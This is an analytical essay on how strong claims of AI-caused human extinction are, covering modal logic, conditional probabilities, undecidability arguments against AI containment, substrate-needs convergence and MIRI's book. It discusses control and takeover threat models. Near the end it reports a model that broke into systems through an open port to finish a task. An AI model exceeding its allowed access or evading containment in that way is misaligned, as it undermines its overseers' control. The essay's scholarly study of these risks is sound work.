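# Inevitable, likely by default, or conditional: how strong are claims that AI will cause human extinction?

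## What it means to say that extinction is inevitable, the default, or conditional

Human extinction from artificial intelligence (AI) would mean that AI systems cause the death of every human, on purpose or as a side effect of pursuing something else. The worry is mostly about superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including scientific, economic and military ones. Nobody has built such a system. Books on the danger have appeared regularly since the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014 (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). In 2023, hundreds of prominent people in AI signed a statement that reducing this risk should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

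Warnings that AI will cause human extinction vary considerably in strength. Remmelt Ellen, who writes on AI safety, holds that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do roughly any intellectual task a human can do, "would necessarily converge on causing the extinction of all humans". *The Problem*, by the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls extinction "the default outcome" if governments do not step in to halt development. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president, Nate Soares, write that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die".

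These sentences differ in modal strength, which is how tightly a claim ties an outcome to its circumstances. The claim may be that the outcome must happen, that it will happen unless somebody prevents it, or that it will happen if certain conditions hold.

The "current techniques" in the book's sentence are the ones behind today's chatbots. Kraus explains that to make a large language model, engineers arrange billions of numbers into a repetitive mathematical structure (a neural network), then spend months adjusting them by running a fairly simple optimization procedure over trillions of words. The numbers determine how the model behaves, but nobody can work out its behavior by reading them, as a programmer can with ordinary code. Developers then train the model further on feedback about its answers. "Present methods" here means training large neural networks on data and feedback in this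 way. This training shapes behavior without specifying goals directly, which is why MIRI describes such systems as "grown" rather than designed. An AI is misaligned when it pursues goals, or behaves in ways, that its developers did not intend.

### What each claim implies

A necessity claim is that extinction follows from general AI whatever people do after building it. Ellen makes such a claim, arguing that selection among the parts of a self-maintaining AI would slowly remake the planet to suit machinery. If Ellen is right, the only protection is never to build general AI.

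To call extinction the default is to claim that it will happen unless somebody takes a countermeasure. This claim always assumes a baseline in which nobody does. In MIRI's version, the countermeasure is a government halt, and the baseline is a world where AI companies carry on. Other writers have other countermeasures in mind, and some use "default" more loosely.

A conditional claim is that extinction will certainly or probably follow if stated conditions hold. Yudkowsky and Soares explicitly make their claim conditional on somebody building a superintelligence with roughly today's techniques and understanding.

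The necessity claim implies the book's conditional claim, but not vice versa. A superintelligence can by definition do whatever a human mind can do, so it counts as general AI. If every general AI leads to extinction, then so does a superintelligence built with present methods. But Yudkowsky and Soares could be right about present methods even if some other method, perhaps generations away, could produce a superintelligence that people could live with. MIRI expects that such methods exist in principle and treats them as a long-term hope, so its researchers reject the necessity claim despite their grim forecasts.

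Either of these claims needs a further premise to become a default claim: that someone will build the AI it describes if nobody intervenes. That premise is a forecast about companies, governments and engineering, and it needs its own evidence. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky and Soares offer some. Executives plan to build superintelligence and stand to profit from it, AI could automate AI research, and no law of physics keeps silicon minds below biological ones. They conclude that superintelligence will arrive "at some point". To yield a prediction of extinction, their conditional claim would need the stronger forecast that it will arrive soon and by present methods. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, makes the same distinction in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply to a blogger's review of the book. Harms separates the title thesis from the claim that building superintelligence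 with something like modern methods is plausible, and considers the timing much harder to predict.

A default claim does not imply the book's conditional claim either. If nobody intervenes, extinction might be likely for some other reason, for instance because people use obedient AI systems well short of superintelligence to make weapons.

All of these claims are conditional in a loose sense. Ellen's depends on somebody building general AI, and MIRI's depends on governments not intervening. In practice, the claims differ in how many opportunities people still have to change the outcome, and at what stage.

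### Necessary links and unavoidable outcomes

*'The' Modal Fallacy* (Swartz, 1993) illustrates a very common mistake with the example of Swartz's brother Paul, who has two sons and a daughter. Anyone who has two sons and a daughter must have at least one son. The mistake is to conclude that Paul had to have a son, when he might have had no children at all. Only the link between the two facts is necessary.

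Logicians write □ for "necessarily" and → for "if … then". Let T stand for "Paul has two sons and a daughter" and S for "Paul has a son". The true statement is □(T → S), in which the box covers the whole conditional, and the false one is T → □S, in which it covers only S. The part the box covers is called its scope, so some philosophers call the mistake the modal scope fallacy.

Let B stand for "somebody builds it" and D for "everyone dies". The statement □(B → D) means "necessarily, if anyone builds it, everyone dies", so there is no possible course of events in which somebody builds it and anyone survives. The statement B → □D means "if anyone builds it, everyone's death becomes unavoidable". If □(B → D) is true and somebody builds it, everyone dies, but it does not follow that everyone had to die, because the builders could have chosen not to build it. Neither statement implies B, so a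 person can accept both and still expect that nobody will ever build it.

Ignoring scope can easily lead to fatalism. Swartz retells Aristotle's puzzle of the sea battle, in which two admirals are preparing for a battle tomorrow. The fatalist argues that it is already either true or false that the first admiral will win, so nothing either admiral does today makes any difference. But the only necessary truth here is that *if* the first admiral is going to win, then the first admiral will win, and the victory itself still depends on ships and planning.

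An event can also become unavoidable at a particular time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Modality* (1999) traces this idea from Aristotle to Boethius, who held that an event can be necessary when it happens without having been necessary beforehand. This is the natural way to read "if anyone builds it, everyone's death becomes unavoidable". On that reading, everyone's death remains avoidable until someone builds it, so anyone who believes the sentence has a strong reason to prevent that.

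"Must" sometimes describes what a speaker knows and sometimes what is already settled. In *How Conditionals Restrict*, Boylan gives the example of someone who knows they will miss tonight's party because they have decided to, although they could still leave work early and go. Similarly, a forecaster might be certain that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, only because they are certain that nobody would switch the system off in time. On this view, people could have survived but failed to act. The forecaster's certainty is enough for a confident conditional claim, but a necessity claim about general AI requires that nothing people could do after building it would let them survive. If the box in □(B → D) also ranges over all those actions, the two formulas are nearly equivalent in practice.

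### How an if-clause narrows "must" and "probably"

The scope mistake is easy to make in English because "must" sits right beside the consequent, as in "if it's not in the kitchen, it must be in the bathroom". The linguist Angelika Kratzer gave an influential explanation of such sentences in *Conditional Necessity and Possibility* (1979), arguing that if-clauses restrict operators, which are words such as "must", "might" and "usually" that range over a set of cases. The if-clause in the kitchen sentence rules out the cases where the lost object is in the kitchen. "Must" is then right if the object is in the bathroom in every remaining case, "might" if it is there in at least one, and "probably" if the bathroom cases have most of the remaining probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* credits the philosopher David Lewis with the underlying idea, which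 is easiest to see with "usually". "Usually, if Mary visits, she brings her dog" means that she brings her dog on most of her visits, however rare those visits are.

On this account, the "must" in "if anyone builds it, everyone must die" covers only the futures in which somebody builds it. Boylan defends the corresponding principle that "if A, must C" is equivalent to "it must be that if A then C". So the position of "must" in an English sentence does not show that the speaker meant the stronger, narrow-scope claim. A listener who drops the if-clause but keeps the "must" misreads the claim as covering all futures, including those in which nobody builds it.

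If something must happen in every case in a set, it must also happen in any part of that set, which is why the necessity claim also applies to the narrower case of present methods. But something that is probable across the whole set may not be probable in every part. Swartz imagines a disease ward where 98% of pneumonia patients recover, but only 23% of those in their eighties and 11% of those with congestive heart failure. Josephine has pneumonia, is in her eighties and has a failing heart, so none of these figures can simply be taken as her chance of recovery. Likewise, "if anyone builds general AI, everyone probably dies" does not imply that everyone probably dies if a cautious international project builds it.

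The book's sentence says "will die", without "must" or "probably". Kratzer proposes that such bare conditionals contain an unpronounced operator, perhaps a silent "must". If the operator is "must", a single realistic way to survive would make the sentence false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects with the example "if you buy the lottery ticket, you will lose". A silent "must" would make this remark false, because the ticket might win, yet the remark is very probably right. On the rival, suppositional view, people judge a conditional by supposing the if-clause and asking how probable the rest then is.

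The suppositional reading fits the book's sentence better. Yudkowsky and Soares insist that they are not exaggerating, but they describe the sentence as the most direct extrapolation from present knowledge, evidence and "institutional conduct". Claims about how institutions will behave are predictions, and predictions have exceptions. MIRI, making nearly the same claim, calls extinction "the expected outcome". Both descriptions suggest a very high conditional probability rather than a law without exceptions.

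### Strength, confidence and severity

The strength of a claim is separate from how confident someone is that it's true. For example, a person can give Ellen's necessity claim, which is very strong, a one-in-five chance of being true and still be certain of the weak claim that AI *might* kill everyone.

The two are easy to confuse because they can lead to the same probability of extinction. Suppose Ana gives the necessity claim a 20% chance of being true, and thinks that if it is false, general AI would carry a 5% chance of extinction. If somebody builds general AI, her estimate of the chance of extinction is 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 5%, or 24%. Ben also estimates 24%, but he rejects the necessity claim and thinks the outcome will depend on luck and human effort after general AI is built. A proof that the necessity claim is false would lower Ana's estimate to 5% and leave Ben's unchanged. Ben also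 has more reason to value safety work done after general AI is built, since most of Ana's 24% comes from the possibility that no such work can succeed.

Harms accuses critics of Yudkowsky and Soares of confusing the strength of a claim with confidence in it. Harms says their book argues that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with modern methods, but not that readers should be more than 90% confident of this. Harms shares their pessimism but thinks a non-expert who becomes equally pessimistic from reading this one short book has made an error. The distinction is fair, but it does not fully answer the critics. People normally add "probably" or "I think" to a conditional when they see realistic exceptions to it, so an unqualified "will die" invites readers to assume that Yudkowsky and Soares see none. A reviewer such as Kraus, who finds their confidence premature, is responding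 to something they chose to convey.

The third consideration is severity, or how bad the outcome would be. Extinction means the death of every human. Disempowerment means humanity's permanent loss of control over its future, whether or not anyone dies, and a collapse of civilization could leave many survivors. Any of these outcomes can be called inevitable, the default, or conditional, so a person can consistently think disempowerment is inevitable and extinction is unlikely. A grave outcome can also matter even if it is unlikely. The blogger whom Harms answers puts the chance that misaligned AI kills everyone or takes the world out of human hands at 2.6%, calls that number insane, and urges readers to consider careers in AI alignment. The 2023 statement was only about severity and priority, so people could sign it whether they held any of the three claims or none.

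### Conditional and unconditional probability

Putting numbers on a conditional claim calls for a conditional probability, the chance of one thing on the supposition of another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* gives the usual definition as a ratio. In the notation used above, where P means "the probability of" and the upright bar means "given":

P(D | B) = P(B and D) / P(B), provided that P(B) is above zero.

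The chance that a fair die shows a six if it lands even is 1/3, the ratio of sixes to even faces. Reading "if even, then six" as "either not even, or six" would give 2/3 instead, because that is true of four of the six faces (1, 3, 5 and 6). The ratio is the answer people want, and *If-Clauses and Probability Operators* derives it from the Lewis and Kratzer account by letting the if-clause restrict a probability in the way it restricts a "must".

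An unconditional probability weighs in every possible circumstance, including that nobody ever builds the technology. It comes from adding up the routes to the outcome:

P(D) = P(B) × P(D | B) + P(not B) × P(D | not B).

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance that somebody builds superintelligence by present methods, a 95% chance of extinction if somebody does, and a 2% chance if nobody does. The unconditional probability of extinction is then 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.485, or 48.5%. The table shows the results for lower chances of building it, with the other two numbers unchanged.

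| Chance that somebody builds it by present methods | Chance of extinction if so | Unconditional chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 48.5% |
| 25% | 95% | 25.3% |
| 10% | 95% | 11.3% |
| 1% | 95% | 2.9% |

The right-hand column falls by more than nine-tenths while the conditional claim stays just as dire. This is why Harms objects to people who answer the book by pointing out that humanity might stop. That is a reason to think superintelligence is less likely to be built, which Yudkowsky and Soares would welcome because they want humanity to stop. To challenge the conditional claim, these critics would need evidence about what happens if humanity does not stop. The shorthand "either nobody builds it, or everyone dies" works even less well here than it did with the die. Its probability rises from 97.5% in the top row to 99.5% in the third, even though a treaty against superintelligence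 is not evidence that superintelligence is deadly.

The same calculation can include a default claim. Suppose there is a 50% chance that governments intervene, and the chance of building is 5% if they do and 95% if they do not. The overall chance of building is still 50%. If intervention affects extinction only by changing whether building happens, the chance of extinction is about 90% without intervention and about 7% with it, which again averages to 48.5%. One person can therefore consistently put the chance of extinction at 95% given building, about 90% without intervention, and 48.5% overall. The "upward of 90%" that MIRI reports for its research leadership is likewise conditional on the absence of an aggressive near-term policy response.

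In practice, the 95% might not stay fixed, because it is an average over all the ways somebody could build superintelligence by present methods, and a policy may stop some builders and not others. Suppose half of the 50% chance of building it came from careful projects with a 92% chance of disaster, and half from reckless ones with a 98% chance. A treaty that only the careful projects obeyed would cut the chance of building it to 25% but raise the conditional chance of disaster to 98%.

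An unconditional figure also doesn't show how likely someone thinks superintelligence is to be built, or how likely to be fatal. The 11.3% in the table belongs to someone who thinks superintelligence built by present methods would almost surely be fatal but is unlikely to be built. Someone else could reach 11.3% by thinking it 95% likely to be built and only about 12% likely to kill everyone. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky once told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI, which is also an unconditional figure. The book's conditional claim does not by itself support that forecast, because even if superintelligence were certain to be fatal, and AI carried a 2% risk without it, the chance of superintelligence being built would also have to be about 99.5%.

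## The claim that extinction must follow once general AI exists

Two lines of argument point toward the necessity claim, that nothing can save anyone once general AI exists. Some computer scientists argue that nobody can guarantee control over advanced AI, based on theorems about what programs cannot determine about other programs. Ellen and the systems theorist Forrest Landry, Ellen's mentor, argue from natural selection among machine parts. Of these writers, only Ellen and Landry conclude that everyone must die.

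### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is the question of whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can answer this question correctly in every case.

The proof starts by supposing that somebody has written such a program, called Halt. Given the text of any program and an input, Halt always outputs the correct answer, "stops" or "runs forever". A programmer could then use Halt to write another program, Contrary. Contrary reads a program's text, uses Halt to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text as input, and does the opposite. When Contrary runs on its own text, it runs forever if Halt outputs "stops" and stops if Halt outputs "runs forever". Halt is wrong either way, so it cannot exist. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question undecidable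 if no program can answer every instance of it correctly.

In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to almost every question about what programs do. Rice's theorem covers any property that some programs have and others lack, as long as it depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the program's text, such as whether it is under 100 lines long, which anyone can check by counting.

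The proof shows that anyone who could check every program for the property could also solve the halting problem. To find out whether program T stops on input I, they could write a new program that first runs T on I and then behaves like a program that has the property. If T never stops, the new program never reaches its second step and so lacks the property. Checking the new program for the property would show whether T stops. (If programs that do nothing have the property, the same argument works with the opposite property.)

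### Applying the theorems to AI

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) use the halting problem to show that no program can perfectly check whether other programs will cause harm. Their example is a program that runs another program, T, on an input, I, and then follows an instruction to harm people. T runs in isolation and can't hurt anyone, so the whole program causes harm if and only if T stops. A perfect harm checker could therefore tell whether any program stops on a given input, which is impossible.

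They define a superintelligent machine as containable if some control strategy blocks it whenever it would harm humans and otherwise lets it act. They assume that a superintelligence could run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world. A strategy that always blocked and allowed correctly would need the perfect harm checker, and they conclude that containment is "in principle, impossible".

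In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) extends the argument to AI that rewrites itself. The proof assumes an update rule that turns each version of a system into the next and turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. Under some technical conditions, no procedure can tell, for every program, whether the next update will change its safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same status through an update. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a second AI could not solve this problem by supervising the first, because a supervisor able to understand a general AI would also be a general AI and would need its own supervisor.

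A real computer has only finitely many states to check. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that people can therefore check one fixed, finite system in principle, although the work may take astronomically long. But whether a guarantee holds for all possible finite systems at once is still undecidable, by a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950.

### Why undecidable does not mean unsafe

None of these theorems shows that any AI will harm anyone. Rice's theorem applies only to properties that some programs have and others lack, so applying it to safety assumes that some programs are safe. If every general AI were certain to kill everyone, a checker could simply print "deadly" for each one and always be right. So if the question is undecidable among general AIs, some of them must be safe, which counts against the necessity claim.

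Undecidability also concerns whole classes of programs, and people can often settle the question for the particular programs they care about. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with busy beavers, which are the programs of a given size that write the most symbols before stopping. No general procedure can identify them for every size. In 2016 the five-state case was still open because nobody had proved whether about 40 very small programs ever stop. An online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled all of them in 2024 with a computer-checked proof.

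Gumbau Mezquita overlooks this distinction in concluding that a safety certificate can last only if a system has stopped changing its behavior. A program that learned one more digit of pi every day and could output only digits would never stop changing its behavior, yet a short proof would show that it will never output anything else. Gumbau Mezquita would call this program narrow rather than general, which is fair, but then the danger must come from some feature of general AI that the theorem doesn't describe. Gumbau Mezquita also notes that the result does not imply that self-modifying systems "are in fact unsafe".

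Alfonseca and colleagues also use a very demanding definition of containment, under which needless caution counts as failure. A guard program that blocks every AI action it has no proof is harmless will never permit harm, provided the proofs are sound. It still fails the definition because it will sometimes block harmless actions. Such a guard could make the AI much less useful. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that machines able to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change could not work within the limits of present verification techniques. People may well refuse to accept an AI that restricted, but that is a prediction about their choices, and the claim that extinction must follow has to hold whatever they choose.

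Alfonseca and colleagues concede that people run billions of programs without proof that they are safe, and are right to be confident for practical purposes that their phones won't start a nuclear war. They doubt that this confidence would extend to superintelligence, and say computability theory cannot settle the matter. Their doubt is reasonable, since a phone app doesn't search for ways around its safeguards and a superintelligence might. Rice's theorem leaves open whether it would, because that depends on the system's goals and abilities.

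### What Yampolskiy considers impossible

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, goes further than saying that safety cannot be guaranteed. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he writes that people will not find a safe design for superintelligence because "no such design is possible".

His central argument distinguishes four types of control, which he illustrates with a self-driving car whose passenger says "Please stop the car!"

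| Type of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway |
| Implicit | Pulls over at the first safe place |
| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger wants a restroom and drives to a rest stop |
| Delegated | Needs no order, and stops at a gym because the passenger could use a workout |

Yampolskiy argues against explicit control with a paradox: if a person orders the AI to "Disobey!", it disobeys whether or not it follows the order. Under delegated control, the AI makes the decisions, so people have no control. He treats implicit and aligned control as compromises that guarantee neither safety nor control.

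The paradox shows that nothing, including a human employee, can follow every conceivable order. An AI could reply that the order made no sense without endangering anyone. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey by the computer scientist Mario Brcic and Yampolskiy, lists the uncontrollability of AI as proved without full rigor and "under degenerate conditions". It concludes that logical results of this kind rule out 100% guarantees of security.

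Yampolskiy treats anything less than a 100% guarantee of safety as unsafe, because where humanity's existence is at stake "there is no such thing as partial safety". He also holds that every security system eventually fails. A small, constant risk does add up. A 0.1% chance of disaster each year comes to about 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years, and it approaches certainty after that. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the total never exceeds 2%. Eventual failure is certain only if the risk doesn't fall fast enough, and proving that the risk is never zero doesn't show how fast it falls.

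Even if humanity were certain to lose control of AI, extinction would not necessarily follow. Yampolskiy himself says, "Loss of control to AI doesn't necessarily mean existential risk". He compares humanity's choice to that of babies, who are better off with capable parents but do not control them. In *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, his publisher's announcement of a later book, he says the outcome "could be prosperity or extinction" and warns of "an almost guaranteed event with potential to cause an existential catastrophe".

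In the 2022 paper, he considers the arrival of misaligned AI almost guaranteed if there is no effective safety program. That is a default claim, and he treats the catastrophe that might follow as only a possibility. He considers it strictly impossible for people to keep complete and permanent control of a superintelligence while remaining safe. So his necessity claim is about something close to disempowerment, and it applies to superintelligence rather than to every general AI. His language is sometimes darker, as when he writes that a superintelligence without proper control would be disastrous for everyone. But he ends by saying that people can make AI safer in proportion to their efforts, which suggests he doesn't think extinction is certain whatever they do.

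An article in Scientific American cites the paper as showing that "there is no solution" to the control problem. The article reports Yampolskiy's conclusion fairly but treats it as settled, although the 2021 survey had described it as only loosely proved.

### Building AI from parts with proofs

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept the undecidability results, which show that no procedure can check the safety of every arbitrary AI, but argue that engineers can still build AIs that are provably safe. Engineers can prove that a few components are safe and that certain ways of combining them preserve safety, then build systems using only those components and methods. This yields infinitely many systems with proofs of safety.

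One of their designs uses an AI that always stops after a limited number of steps. A separate program, the judge, checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. The combined system can therefore never emit an output that the judge rejects, even if nobody understands how the AI works.

As Melo and colleagues acknowledge, the hard part is then writing the judge, the program that has to recognize acceptable outputs. When a model runs in a loop as an agent, a judge that examines outputs one at a time can also miss harm, since the harm may come from a long series of individually acceptable steps. Melo and colleagues want the whole loop to have a guaranteed end as well, which would make its safety checkable in principle but wouldn't make it safe. Checking every possible input is infeasible in practice, because an input of just 300 bits, less than 40 characters of ordinary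 text, has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Gumbau Mezquita replies that a proof about one finite system no longer holds once the system rewrites itself. This is a good reason to restrict how an AI can rewrite itself, and such a restriction is compatible with what Melo and colleagues propose. Gumbau Mezquita treats unrestricted self-modification as part of what makes an AI general. But people perform the full range of human intellectual tasks without being able to redesign their own brains, so an AI could presumably match them without being able to redesign itself.

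Despite Rice's theorem, researchers have proved detailed properties of particular programs, such as seL4, an operating system kernel (the core program that manages a computer's hardware). In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported, in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, a machine-checked proof that the kernel's C code meets a formal specification. Among other things, the proof rules out buffer overflows and null-pointer dereferences, two common memory errors. The work took about 20 person-years, and the team found and fixed bugs in the code along the way.

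No algorithm can determine for every program whether it will ever make a memory error, yet there is a proof that the seL4 operating system kernel never will. A computer checks every step, so people can rely on the proof without trusting those who wrote it or being able to write it themselves. This partly answers Yampolskiy's claim that a controller must be at least as smart as what it controls. But the proof covers only precisely stated properties of ordinary software, and it assumes that the compiler and the hardware work correctly. It doesn't cover the behavior of any AI model, and "harms nobody" is much harder to define than "makes no memory errors".

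### Substrate-needs convergence

Ellen and Landry's argument does end in extinction. They call it substrate-needs convergence, after the substrate, or physical material, of machines. Unlike instrumental convergence, the thesis that some means serve almost any final goal, it doesn't depend on what an AI is trying to achieve. Ellen's argument needs five premises, the last of them partly implicit:

1. Hardware wears out, so an AI that survives without people must run the mines, chemical plants and chip factories that make its replacement parts.
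2. The AI's parts and code keep varying as it learns and rebuilds itself. Variants that happen to change their surroundings in ways that help to maintain or copy them become more common.
3. The AI's control systems can detect and correct only some of these changes, so the rest accumulate.
4. Machines and people need different conditions. Human bodies need roughly room temperature throughout their lives, while making hardware involves extreme temperatures and toxic chemicals.
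5. Nothing else stops the process before the Earth becomes uninhabitable for people.

On this account, good intentions don't help, because the selection acts on side effects that neither the designers nor the AI can track. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, the introduction to a series of essays on the theory, calls it "impossible in principle" to build a self-sufficient machine ecosystem compatible with biological life.

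The predicted process is slower than those in most AI warnings. Landry estimates that it would cause extinction across the whole ecosystem in less than 500 years. That is still very fast for evolution, and Ellen attributes this speed to advantages that machines have over early life. Machines can copy code almost instantly, replace hardware within months, and repurpose complex functions that already exist.

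The theory also applies only to machinery that can maintain and reproduce itself without people, which excludes every present system. A general AI in the ordinary sense could do any intellectual task while people still ran the power stations and chip factories. Ellen avoids this gap by including self-maintenance in the definition of AGI, but the claim then covers fewer systems. To show that general AI as such leads to extinction, Ellen would have to add that every general AI eventually takes over its own supply chain, whatever people do to prevent it. Ellen's definition also excludes biological hardware. When a critic suggested that an AI could move to a living substrate, Ellen replied that it would no longer be artificial.

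### Whether selection must win

Critics of the theory mostly accept that such a selection pressure would exist, but deny that it must overcome every opposing pressure. One critic, who debated Ellen at length, pointed out that most Hindus in India have refused to eat cattle for thousands of years, although doing so would provide food. A machine civilization might have an equally durable norm against damaging the Earth. It could also expand elsewhere in the solar system, or use many independent safeguards that would all have to fail at once. Another critic suggested that many copies of an AI could continually inspect one another's software and deactivate any copy that had changed.

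Ellen answers that a few thousand years is short in evolutionary terms, and that cattle and humans need nearly the same environment. Restraint among machines would have to be almost universal, because a small group that stayed on Earth and kept expanding would be enough to kill everyone. Ellen accepts that error correction works for simple faults such as a flipped bit, but doubts that it can catch subtle effects spread across an industrial system. Redundant safeguards work when engineers know what they are protecting against, but learning machinery keeps changing in ways its designers did not foresee.

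Ellen and the critics disagree about whether any control system could remove harmful variants faster than they spread. Suppose a harmful variant leaves 5% more copies per generation than its rivals. If nothing removes it, it can grow from one in a million to half the population in about 280 generations. If error correction removes 10% of its copies per generation, its numbers are multiplied by 1.05 × 0.90 = 0.945 each generation, so it dies out. Ellen's claim requires that, under every possible control system, some harmful variant arises that the system removes too slowly, so a single system that removes every harmful variant fast enough would refute it.

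Ellen's main argument for the stronger claim is a "fundamental inequality": selection acts through all the physical effects that machines have on their surroundings, but a control system can sense, model and correct only a small part of them. This is plausible, but it doesn't prove that control must fail. A thermostat keeps a room warm without tracking every air molecule, because it only has to keep one quantity within bounds. Brcic and Yampolskiy make a similar point about a theorem in control theory, which holds that the simplest optimal regulator must model the system it regulates. They note that a regulator can be good enough without being optimal.

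Ellen replies that temperature and pressure are misleadingly easy examples, and that people depend on countless subtler conditions. That may be so, but Ellen has not shown that these conditions are too numerous for any possible system to protect. Ellen instead asks critics to show that the selection forces are simple enough to model. But Ellen is making a claim about all possible systems, so the burden of proof is Ellen's. Ellen also reports that one reader of the debate thought the claim that evolution would overwhelm all control was more asserted than proven.

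The critic who gave the cattle example thought the argument might show that safe AI is unachievable in practice, but not that it is logically impossible. Ellen responded, correctly, that practical impossibility would also be reason enough to restrict AI development. But "we will probably never manage to control it" is a weaker claim than "nothing could control it", and it depends on evidence about engineering and institutions.

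### What a valid argument would have to show

A single general AI that people could survive, given the right response, would disprove the claim that extinction must follow. Suppose a team builds a general AI on an isolated computer, runs it for an afternoon and then deletes it. For the claim to be true, even this must lead to everyone's death. Substrate-needs convergence can't explain why it would, because the machine makes no parts and the process would take centuries. The undecidability theorems can't either, because they don't show what any particular AI will do in an afternoon.

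The argument from computability would need the premise that every general AI eventually does something that kills everyone, and that nobody can stop it beforehand. The argument from selection would need a proof that general AI always becomes self-sufficient, and a limit on control that applies to the specific conditions people need to stay alive. It would also have to show that neither people nor the machines could end the process at any point in those centuries.

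A defender could object that the afternoon experiment is unrealistic, because other teams would build general AI too, and competition would keep them from deleting it. That may well be right, but the argument would then depend on a forecast of what companies and governments will do, and its conclusion would be that extinction is likely unless they act differently.

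## The claim that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone

Yudkowsky and Soares make a narrower claim, about superintelligence built in roughly today's way. They write in their book's central sentence, which Kraus quotes in full, that everyone on Earth will die if "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and "based on anything remotely like the present understanding of AI".

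Techniques are the methods developers use to build a system, and understanding is what they know about why it behaves as it does. A company could keep today's training procedure but learn to read a model's goals from its numbers, so that only the first condition still held. Another company could invent a new procedure and understand its products no better than before. The book's prediction requires both conditions, so it doesn't cover either company.

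MIRI words the claim slightly differently in *The Problem*, where it expects extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like the field's "current technical understanding or methods". Read strictly, this is a stronger claim, because the "or" means that either condition alone would be enough. MIRI may not have intended the difference, but the stronger claim would rule out making today's neural networks safe by understanding them better.

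### How the wording developed

Yudkowsky had attached similar conditions to his warnings for years. In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons for pessimism that he posted in June 2022, he considers alignment, or getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend, too difficult "in practice, using the techniques we actually have". He would call alignment solved if anyone at all survived. The essay's scope is wider than the book's because it is about AGI and covers both the current pathway and "any other pathway we can easily jump to".

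In March 2023 Yudkowsky argued in TIME that everyone would most likely die if somebody built an AI of superhuman intelligence "under anything remotely like the current circumstances". Those circumstances include more than technique, since he also complains in the article that companies are rushing and that there is no plan. In a note added two days later to rebut the accusation that he had called for nuclear strikes, he summarized the article as saying that everyone "will die" if anyone anywhere builds a sufficiently powerful AI under such conditions. This summary omits "most likely" and is almost identical to the book's sentence.

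By 2025, MIRI and the book had narrowed the condition from "circumstances" to present methods and understanding. These conditions are still sometimes omitted. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares write that "we know that smarter-than-human AI is lethally dangerous", without specifying how it is built.

### Why MIRI's claim is not a necessity claim

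Yudkowsky's 2022 list, *AGI Ruin*, treats building an aligned superintelligence as possible in principle. He thinks people could probably do it in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the simple ideas that work in practice. In TIME he guessed that finding out how to survive superintelligence could take 30 years or more, and MIRI thinks it could easily take several generations of researchers. MIRI wants development to stop at least until scientists agree that they can build superintelligence without destroying humanity, a condition that would make no sense if doing so were impossible.

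MIRI's estimate that extinction is more than 90% likely is conditional on something different, that there is no aggressive near-term policy response. Present methods and government inaction may well occur together, but either can occur without the other, as the table shows for futures in which somebody builds superintelligence.

| | Built with present methods and understanding | Built with new methods and understanding |
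|---|---|---|
| No aggressive policy response | The book's sentence applies, and so does the 90% figure | Only the 90% figure applies |
| Aggressive policy response | Only the book's sentence applies, for instance to a secret project that evades a ban | Neither applies |

The 90% figure also covers futures in which governments do nothing but nobody manages to build superintelligence. If superintelligence is the only way AI could cause extinction, the figure is the chance that somebody builds it without a policy response, multiplied by the chance that it then kills everyone. Both chances must be above 90% for their product to be above 90%. Two chances of 95%, for example, give 90.25%. MIRI's research leaders are therefore confidently forecasting that somebody will build superintelligence if governments do nothing, as well as that it would kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid part of that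 forecast by treating the arrival date as a "hard call" that nobody can make reliably.

### The argument step by step

The argument starts with the claim that an AI able to finish a year of engineering work has to foresee obstacles, change its plans when something goes wrong, and keep going. MIRI calls this goal-oriented behavior, meaning that the AI persistently changes the world in ways that bring about a particular outcome, whether or not it has anything like human desires. MIRI's main example is the chess program Stockfish, which adapts to whatever its opponent does and never stops playing to win. Companies train AI to work this way because it is useful. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) retells an example from the book, in which OpenAI's model o1 had to retrieve files by breaking into computer systems. The programmers had forgotten to start one of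 the servers, but the model found an open port, started the server itself and completed the task.

Stockfish does nothing to stop anyone from closing the program, because its calculations cover only the chessboard. A dangerous AI would need goals that concern the wider world and last longer than one task. Training AI to run long projects in the real world could plausibly produce such goals, but they don't follow from persistence alone.

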